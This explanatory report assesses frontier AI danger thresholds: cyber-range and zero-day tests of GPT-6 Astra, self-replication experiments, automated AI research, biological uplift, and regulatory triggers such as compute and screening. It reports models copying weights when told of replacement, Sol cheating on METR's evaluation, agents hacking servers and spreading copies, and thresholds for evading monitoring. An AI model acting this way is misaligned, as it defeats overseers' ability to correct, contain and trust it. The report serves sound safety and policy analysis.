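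Astra supplied the skill needed to adapt the browser attack, with little human intervention. The experts asked for the adaptation but did not explain how to overcome the missing protections, and an attacker would have noticed on their own that the exploit failed against the real browser.

A more serious limitation is that outsiders can't examine the result. OpenAI sensibly withheld the product names and configuration details because some computers may not yet be patched. The maintainers who received its reports could confirm them. The launch announcement refers to "hardened browsers" and "operating-systems" in the plural, while the system card describes one success of each kind.

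Attackers often lack the source code that Astra had in these tests, but OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench suggest that this would be less of an obstacle than it used to be. The benchmark requires a model to work out how compiled programs function without their source code. It uses 19 privately developed programs that are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data. Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

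OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that assesses the offensive abilities of AI systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Some require finding a new flaw, and others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the challenges and Sol solved 34.

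One of the zero-days was in a widely deployed database system and would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app that was only supposed to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol.

Irregular groups its challenges by expected difficulty, but the results fit those expectations poorly. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%, rising slightly with expected difficulty. Human difficulty may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model, so it would be risky to assume that the seven Elite challenges, which neither model solved, are far beyond models' abilities.

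Irregular also concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". For example, Astra exploited the part of a common browser that runs web programs, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

That conclusion seems to conflict with that of OpenAI, whose own experts watched Astra break out of a browser's sandbox. The results may differ because OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of helper agents and more than a day to work, while Irregular's tests ran without the public internet. Or the two may mean different things by "hardened". Neither has published enough detail to show which explanation is right, but Irregular's result doesn't rule out OpenAI's. If OpenAI's account of the browser test is accurate, Astra can defeat at least some targets that most people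 would call hardened.

### Attacking a whole network

Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to study the later stages of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its designers built in a weakness for the attacker to find.

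Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking test, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

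These results were already a large change from two years earlier, when the best models could barely do beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI, as reported by The Decoder. But the networks were vulnerable, and AISI had given Mythos explicit instructions and access to them. The Last Ones therefore tests whether a model can complete a long attack. It can't show that a model would find a way into a network that no one had left vulnerable, so it provides little evidence about hardened targets.

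For that purpose, AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the designers planted no route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

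Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and software on each machine that looks for attacks. Each model starts with a computer connected to the network but no login. Its goal is to obtain the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research division's main administrator account. An attacker can use the hash to take over the account. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

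AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI had designated in September, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any of its runs.

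The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so each success cost only as much as a single run.

AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is relevant to the second condition for Critical, which requires novel strategies and so excludes models that only repeat well-known attacks.

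The most important flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines that face outward. The models still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside, but not whether they could have got that far from outside.

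The test was supposed to measure success against a network without such an error. The error is somewhat realistic, though, since real networks are full of errors that reviewers have missed and attackers exploit, and AISI's own checks failed to catch this one. It also can't explain the result by itself. AISI's description suggests that Sol, the older model, had the same advantage, and if so, the advantage was not nearly enough for Sol to succeed.

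The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one in several other ways. Protective software ran automatically, but no human or AI security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. This may matter more than usual when the goal is to obtain a credential. The systems lacked patches from September onward, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

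AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards as well, so the runs do not show what an ordinary customer could do with either model.

Other limits could make the results understate the risk. AISI regards the results as a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. It also did not measure how much the models could help a skilled attacker, who might need them only for the hardest parts of an attack.

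The absence of defenders is probably the biggest gap between Zero Energy and a real intrusion. A median run of 15 or 43 hours gives a security team time to notice something if it is monitoring for intrusions. Irregular's other tests offer a little evidence on whether defenders would detect Astra. It averaged 59% on ten long attack scenarios, up from 27% for Sol, and solved nine of them at least once, but its score on short challenges in avoiding detection was almost the same as Sol's (52% against 51%).

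Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Help Net Security also reports his estimate that open-weight models, which trail the best models by four to six months, will probably have comparable abilities during 2027.

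### How far Astra meets each condition

OpenAI's short explanation of the designation matches the first condition, and most of the evidence it published concerns exploits. A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so the designation depends mainly on the first.

If OpenAI and Irregular have reported their tests accurately, Astra clearly meets several parts of the first condition. It found zero-days and turned them into working exploits without anyone supplying expertise, both in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests and in Irregular's tests. "All severity levels" is an odd phrase, but the exploits ranged from altering text messages to taking full control of a machine, which covers most of what the phrase could mean. The official release of the browser, at least, was a hardened target by any ordinary standard.

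The claim that Astra can do this in *many* such systems is an inference. The public accounts describe a handful of successful zero-day attacks on real products, and Irregular does not say how many of Astra's 86 successes depended on a new flaw. OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, adds some support. Astra broke 10 of 22 programs modelled on components of OpenAI's own systems, while Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. But these programs are weaker evidence about hardened targets, because OpenAI chose them to find out where its first layer of defence needed strengthening and says that its security doesn't depend on that layer.

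The inference is still reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended programs in wide use, having been targeted by attackers for decades. A model that can defeat one of each in a day or two would probably succeed against a lot of software that is less carefully defended. It might not succeed against the very best-defended systems, as Irregular's failures suggest.

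It is less clear whether the targets were "critical" systems. They were if the term is read broadly enough to include browsers and operating systems, which hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on. But the catastrophes that OpenAI prepares for include the disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. None of the published tests of Astra involved a real system of either kind.

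The best evidence for the second condition came three months after the designation. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra started with only a high-level goal and devised strategies that AISI had not seen before, which meets those two elements of the condition. The network was hardened in most respects, but not all. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are Critical.

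The tests have not shown that Astra can carry out an attack "end-to-end", because the router error meant that no run had to go all the way from outside the network to the goal. Astra's browser exploit would give it a foothold on the computer of an employee who opened a page containing it, and Zero Energy shows what Astra could do from a foothold. But no published test has combined the two, and an attacker would also have to get the employee to open the page. Inferring an end-to-end capability from the separate results assumes that Astra could carry out the combined attack as reliably as its parts, and before anyone stopped it.

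On a fair reading, which relies partly on details OpenAI has not published, Astra meets the first condition. It is close to meeting the second but has not been shown to do so against a defended network. Even if Astra's status depended on the second condition alone, Critical would still be the sensible working assumption, because nobody has properly tested the parts that remain unproven. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, one inside the network and one outside.

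## Self-replication, automated AI research and other candidate capabilities

Breaking into computers fits the definition of a dangerous autonomous capability fairly well, because the attack is itself harmful and a tester can see whether it worked. Most of the other abilities that developers watch for fit less well. A model that copies itself to another server or designs a better model has not yet hurt anyone, while a model that coaches someone through making a pathogen may contribute to enormous harm without acting autonomously.

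### Self-replication

To replicate itself, a model has to obtain computing power, copy over its parameters and the software that makes it an agent, and keep the copy running. This is most of what Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation.

A developer can normally stop a misbehaving agent by switching off its servers. Once the agent has copied itself onto other people's machines, somebody has to find and disable every copy. But copying alone does little damage, so the danger depends on what else the copies can do. A replicating model that can also find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities would be far more dangerous than one that can only send spam.

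Companies try to include harm in their definitions of self-replication. The developer Magic asks whether a model, given its own weights and told to replicate, could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. OpenAI's definition covers a model that causes severe harm through a combination of surviving, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and committing crimes. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, this definition applies only if the model does all this without an ability that OpenAI already tracks, such as cyberattack. A model that spread by hacking would therefore probably count under cybersecurity instead.

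Self-replication used to matter more in AI developers' safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) recounts how Anthropic first listed it as a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Over the same period, models became much better at replicating themselves.

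AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks from RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills that replication requires. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

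RepliBench is better at ruling out the ability to self-replicate than at proving it. AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail at the whole sequence. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, for instance, would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

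Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in 2026 by telling an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Neither could reach its own weights, which stay with its developer, so both copied an open-weight model called Qwen. The test therefore shows that they could install a model on a machine they had hacked, but not that they could have escaped from their developers. A smaller version of Qwen copied its own weights in 33% of runs.

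These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was only 15%. Excluding refusals gives a better measure of ability.

Most of the recent improvement has been in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 produced one in 29 of 36. In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction, the smaller Qwen model spread to three more machines in different countries, exploiting a different flaw on each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the experimenters then stopped it.

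The targets were easy to attack because each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a successful attacker could find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would attract attention.

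His point about soft targets is the stronger one. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine in places where companies run AI models, and the models they tested could only have run on the kind of servers found there. But such servers are scarce, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that a model can both reach and break into.

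Smaller models might avoid this obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

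Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Copies of a self-replicating model might take days to double in number. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any. That is slow for malicious software, but nobody could stop the spread from one central point.

Models have shown little sign of replicating on their own initiative. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their weights elsewhere, though these used special circumstances, such as telling a model that it would be replaced. But a person could launch a replicating agent on purpose, as criminals already do with ordinary computer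 worms.

### Automated AI research

A model automates AI research when it does the work of building better models, such as writing training code and running experiments. If each model speeds up work on the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that a fully autonomous version "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

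*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two dangers. The first is that a company's staff lose track of how their models are built. An agent with aims its developers did not intend could then falsify a safety experiment or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. The second is "adaptation lag", in which AI abilities improve faster than safety measures and governments can respond.

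Adaptation lag affects pre-release testing. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement gives the example of a generation of progress in four weeks. At that pace, developers could produce about five generations of models while AISI built one such range. Testers would have to spend less time on each model or accept that their results described an outdated model. A company could also go through several generations internally before releasing anything. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally.

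Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, developed at a workshop with 20 participants. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. No company will run that experiment, so someone has to estimate both effects.

Agents cross the second threshold if they can quickly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other systems to the point where those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must do this with no more human help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Nobody can safely test this directly, because a successful test would create the dangerous system. Clymer and colleagues call both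 thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, and accept that the second may never be crossed.

Companies have written their own thresholds. The table paraphrases several that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collected in December 2025. Anthropic's entries come from its older policy, and OpenAI's may also be out of date.

| Company and level | What the model must do |
|---|---|
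| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling" |
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
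| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Have already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost |
| Microsoft, Critical | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |
| Amazon | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks |

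Some of these levels describe what a model can do, and others describe what has happened since people started using it. Google DeepMind's acceleration level and one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical are of the second kind. These are easier to verify, but a company can't use them to decide whether to start using a model, because the evidence comes only from use.

Companies report that models already do much of the work. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Taken at face value, that exceeds the High threshold, which is roughly one assistant per researcher. But the comparison assumes that agents work as well as mid-career engineers and that their work is worth doing. An agent that is cheap to run may do many experiments that no researcher would have bothered with.

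Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure. Even if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

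The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol heavily compromised METR's evaluation of it. When a model gets an answer by breaking the rules, the tester can't fairly count it as a success, but also can't conclude that the model would have failed without cheating. As a result, there is no reliable outside estimate of how much research Sol could do unaided.

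OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement if progress continues at its present pace. He also said it is becoming harder to tell how capable a model is, according to Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common international measures of progress towards self-improvement. The proposal suggests that companies do not yet share adequate measures.

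### Biological and chemical weapons

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern the help a model gives a person. Anthropic's older policy had one level for helping people with a basic technical background and a higher one for substantially helping state weapons programmes. Amazon's threshold is expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon. But one of OpenAI's two conditions for its Critical level involves autonomy. A model meets it if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

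Most of the evidence also concerns models helping people. AISI asked models and human experts how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. By 2025, every frontier model it tested beat the experts, and the best model scored almost twice the experts' 44%. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't prove the model was responsible, since persistent people may both use the model more and do better.

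A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who gets a model. One trial, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found that 5.2% of participants with a model completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people versus five. The trial would probably have detected a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

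The result is a good reason not to treat high scores on written questions as proof that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory work requires equipment, materials and practical skill, and a model can't supply all of these through a chat window.

Still, this ability can deserve strict testing even in a model with no autonomy. Autonomy is dangerous largely because it removes the need for a skilled person, and a model that makes an unskilled person skilled has much the same effect. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would try to cause a mass-casualty attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so that the expected number of successes is 0.1. If a model raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number would rise to 10, even though people still did all the physical work. A small chance per person is therefore not enough reassurance when one success could kill thousands.

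A testing rule based only on autonomous abilities would not cover this model. The rule needs a separate condition for uplift, with tests that measure what people can do with the model.

### Fraud, manipulation and evading control

A model reaches Meta's threshold for fraud if it can automate an entire scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Such a model is clearly autonomous, but the severity of the harm is harder to establish because the damage consists of many smaller losses. At $10,000 per victim, a scam would need 10 million victims to do $100 billion of damage. Under a lower definition of severe harm, starting at $1 billion, it would need 100,000.

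Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold also requires severe harm. Testers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but it is much harder to judge whether severe harm would follow, because that depends on who the people are and what they do next.

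Google DeepMind also describes two illustrative levels for evading human control. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could undermine human control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Both levels depend partly on how confident the evaluators are, so a better monitoring system or a more cautious evaluator could change the same model's classification.

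### Which abilities have a usable definition and test

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of protective measures.

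After cyberattack, self-replication is the capability closest to having a usable test, because testers can observe whether a copy is running and whether it can make another. They still need to agree on how well defended the targets should be and how long the copies must survive. Companies stopped using replication as a trigger before these tests existed, and the new results give them a good reason to reconsider, at least for models that can also do serious damage by other means.

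Testers can usefully define biological and chemical uplift by specifying the user and the baseline. A randomised trial can measure it, but a convincing trial would need many more than 153 participants, and a company that releases a new model every few months may not wait for the result. The decision will often rest on written tests and expert judgement about how much those tests overstate the danger.

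Assessing automated AI research depends more on judgement, even though several companies have put numbers in their thresholds. The speed of progress can be measured only after the model has been in use, and earlier signs come mainly from companies' ratings of their own work. Tests for manipulation and evading control are even less settled. For these abilities, whoever decides whether a model belongs in the highest-risk class will have to decide before the evidence is conclusive.

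## How a rule decides which models are covered

If a law required every model with a dangerous autonomous capability to pass the strictest tests before release, a developer would have to run those tests to find out whether the law covered its model, because only the tests reveal the capability. A developer that preferred not to know could skip them and truthfully report that it had found nothing dangerous.

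A rule can start from a trigger that a regulator can check before the expensive testing begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in a "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This gives developers that want to avoid the heavier duties a reason to test their models and disclose the results.

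Possible criteria for covering a model include the computing power used to train it, the size of the company developing it, a measured ability, how close it is to the best existing model, and a past incident. Each of these criteria covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's presumption. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure.

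Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it, so a rule based on a computing threshold can apply before the finished model can be tested. More computing also tends to produce more capable models, but not reliably.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Its search had to include image and video generators, which may use that much computing but be unable to hack computer systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

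The higher US threshold is also falling behind the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that the US order targeted only models above the frontier of the time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Epoch projected around 30 models over that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then.

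The models that a compute threshold misses are a more serious problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below the threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can retrain a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more computing when the model runs. The last requires no additional training. Ansari suggests that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model tries many answers or reasons for longer. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, but the general point is plausible. Astra worked for more than a day on its browser exploit, and a threshold based on training would not count the computing it used in that time.

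Retraining a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A group that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it for hacking would stay far below any computing threshold, unless the rule also counts the original developer's training. A rule that does count it would cover every hobbyist who adjusts a large open model.

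Distilled models are also hard to cover. A developer makes one by training a small model on the answers of a large one, which can give it comparable abilities with much less computing. By the same estimate as before, a model with 9 billion parameters would need about 185 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold would therefore probably miss the 9-billion-parameter model that did well in Anthropic's self-replication tests, along with many small models specialised in hacking or biology.

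Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for an initial screen but aren't enough on their own. A regulator should be particularly reluctant to treat a low compute figure as evidence of safety.

### Revenue and research spending

Anthropic has proposed a federal law whose coverage would also depend on company size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the proposal applies only to developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

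Accountants can check these figures, and small firms can easily tell they are exempt. That matters because heavy obligations could keep useful products off the market. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that startups unable to manage even a light audit might not launch their products.

But a regulator can learn little about what a model can do from its developer's income. Suppose a new company raises $900 million, spends nearly all of it on one training run and has no customers yet. It would be exempt under both figures, however capable its model was. A small firm that distilled a rival's model, or a criminal group that retrained an open one, would also be exempt. But a rich company with a very large but harmless model would be covered.

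The first model to reach a new level of danger will probably come from a rich company, because frontier training is so expensive. This supports using company size to decide which models are covered, but later imitations may come from companies with less money. Company size makes more sense as a trigger for company-wide duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, than for deciding whether to test a particular model.

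### Measured capability

A capability trigger is the most direct kind because it is based on the capabilities the rule is meant to address. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in that class. But the criteria for designation still rely partly on size. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute first. The Commission also gave further work on systemic-risk criteria low priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

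A capability test can flag a harmless model that has memorised the answers. It can miss a dangerous one if the testers give it poor tools, or if the model refuses the task or deliberately does badly. A developer that wants its model to fall outside the rule also has an incentive not to try very hard to bring out the model's capabilities.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release, so developers may give their results an expiry date. A law could set expiry dates too, and require a new test when a developer substantially retrains a model or connects it to powerful new tools.

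### Closeness to the best existing model

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best existing system across a wide range of general benchmarks. A regulator could also measure closeness by training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that a threshold at about a third of the largest model's compute would cover around 7 new models a year, and one at a tenth would cover around 15. These estimates are very uncertain, but the counts stay roughly level over time, whereas the count above any fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate. A testing body with a fixed number of staff could plan around a steady count.

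The weakness of this trigger is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when somebody builds a better one. Suppose that in 2029 a small company releases a model that is as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. It might be exempt because it is well over a year behind the frontier, even though many of the networks Astra could break into in 2026 may still be vulnerable.

Coverage also depends on how fast the field moves. Brundage and colleagues point out that very few systems would qualify if general progress slowed, because a new model has to beat roughly the best score of a year earlier. When scores hardly change, only models near the top can do so. General benchmarks would also miss a specialised model that hacks well but does everything else badly. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. A model that met any one of them would be covered.

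### A past incident

An accident outside the laboratory can show what a model does in conditions that no tester thought to create. Regulators have begun to act on such evidence. After recent incidents, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about every case in which a model had breached containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

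An incident can't be the only trigger, because testing would then begin only after the first disaster. An incident may also show more about a company's carelessness than about its model, since even a fairly weak agent can wipe a database if someone gives it the administrator's password. If reporting an incident brings expensive duties, companies will be tempted to report fewer, unless the penalty for hiding one is worse. Incidents are most useful for covering models that the other triggers missed, along with later versions of those models.

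### Screening in two stages

Because good capability tests are expensive, a rule can first use a broad trigger, which is cheap but inaccurate, to identify the models that need a closer look. Capability tests then determine which of those models face the strictest duty.

Some companies already sort their models roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that set a training-compute threshold. Models below it skip dangerous-capability testing unless they are specialised, for example in biological sequences. Other models spend a few days being compared with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks. If a model looks close to a dangerous level, experts test it for particular skills for a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying. Developers may deliberately send more models to the deeper tests than need them.

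Screening models first can reduce the time spent on full reviews. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release 40 models a year and 4 of them are dangerous. Giving every model a 30-day review would take 1,200 days of review. A screen that catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the other 36 would send an average of 11 models a year to full review (3.8 dangerous and 7.2 not), which would take 330 days. It would miss one dangerous model every five years on average.

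| Screen | Models reviewed | Model-days of review | Dangerous models the screen misses each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 20% | 11 | 330 | 0.2 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 20% | 10 | 300 | 1.2 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 50% | 22 | 659 | 0.04 |

If the screen catches only 70% of the dangerous models, the workload barely changes, but the number it misses rises sixfold, to more than one a year. A regulator could easily fail to notice this, because its staff would be about as busy as before. To find out, it would have to give the full review to a few randomly chosen models that had passed the screen.

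The most cautious screen in the table takes twice as much reviewing as the 95% screen and catches one more dangerous model about every six years, or about 2,000 model-days of review for each additional dangerous model caught. The extra review would be reasonable if a missed model could kill thousands of people, but not if the harm were a few stolen passwords.

The table leaves out the time needed for the screen. At three days per model, screening all 40 would add 120 model-days, which still leaves the total far below 1,200. The table is also based on the assumption that the full review identifies every dangerous model it receives, which no real review will do.

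Cutting the number of reviews from 40 to 11 matters because testers are scarce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a 30-day review took five people working full time, reviewing all 40 models would occupy about 17 people for the whole year, and reviewing 11 would occupy fewer than five. The unit also has other work, and several companies may release models in the same month.

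A single trigger probably won't catch 95% of dangerous models, but a combination might. Suppose a compute threshold catches 70% of them, a quick hacking test catches 80%, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If their errors are unrelated, a rule that covers any model meeting *either* trigger catches 94% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 19% of harmless ones. A rule that requires *both* catches 56% and wrongly flags 1%.

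The 94% figure is optimistic because real errors will overlap, since an obscure specialised model could escape both triggers. The example still shows why the first stage should accept any one of several triggers. Anthropic's framework instead requires both a very large model and a large company, which keeps the number of covered developers small but misses more models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical expertise could quickly exempt harmless models caught by a broader rule.

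### When the line should move

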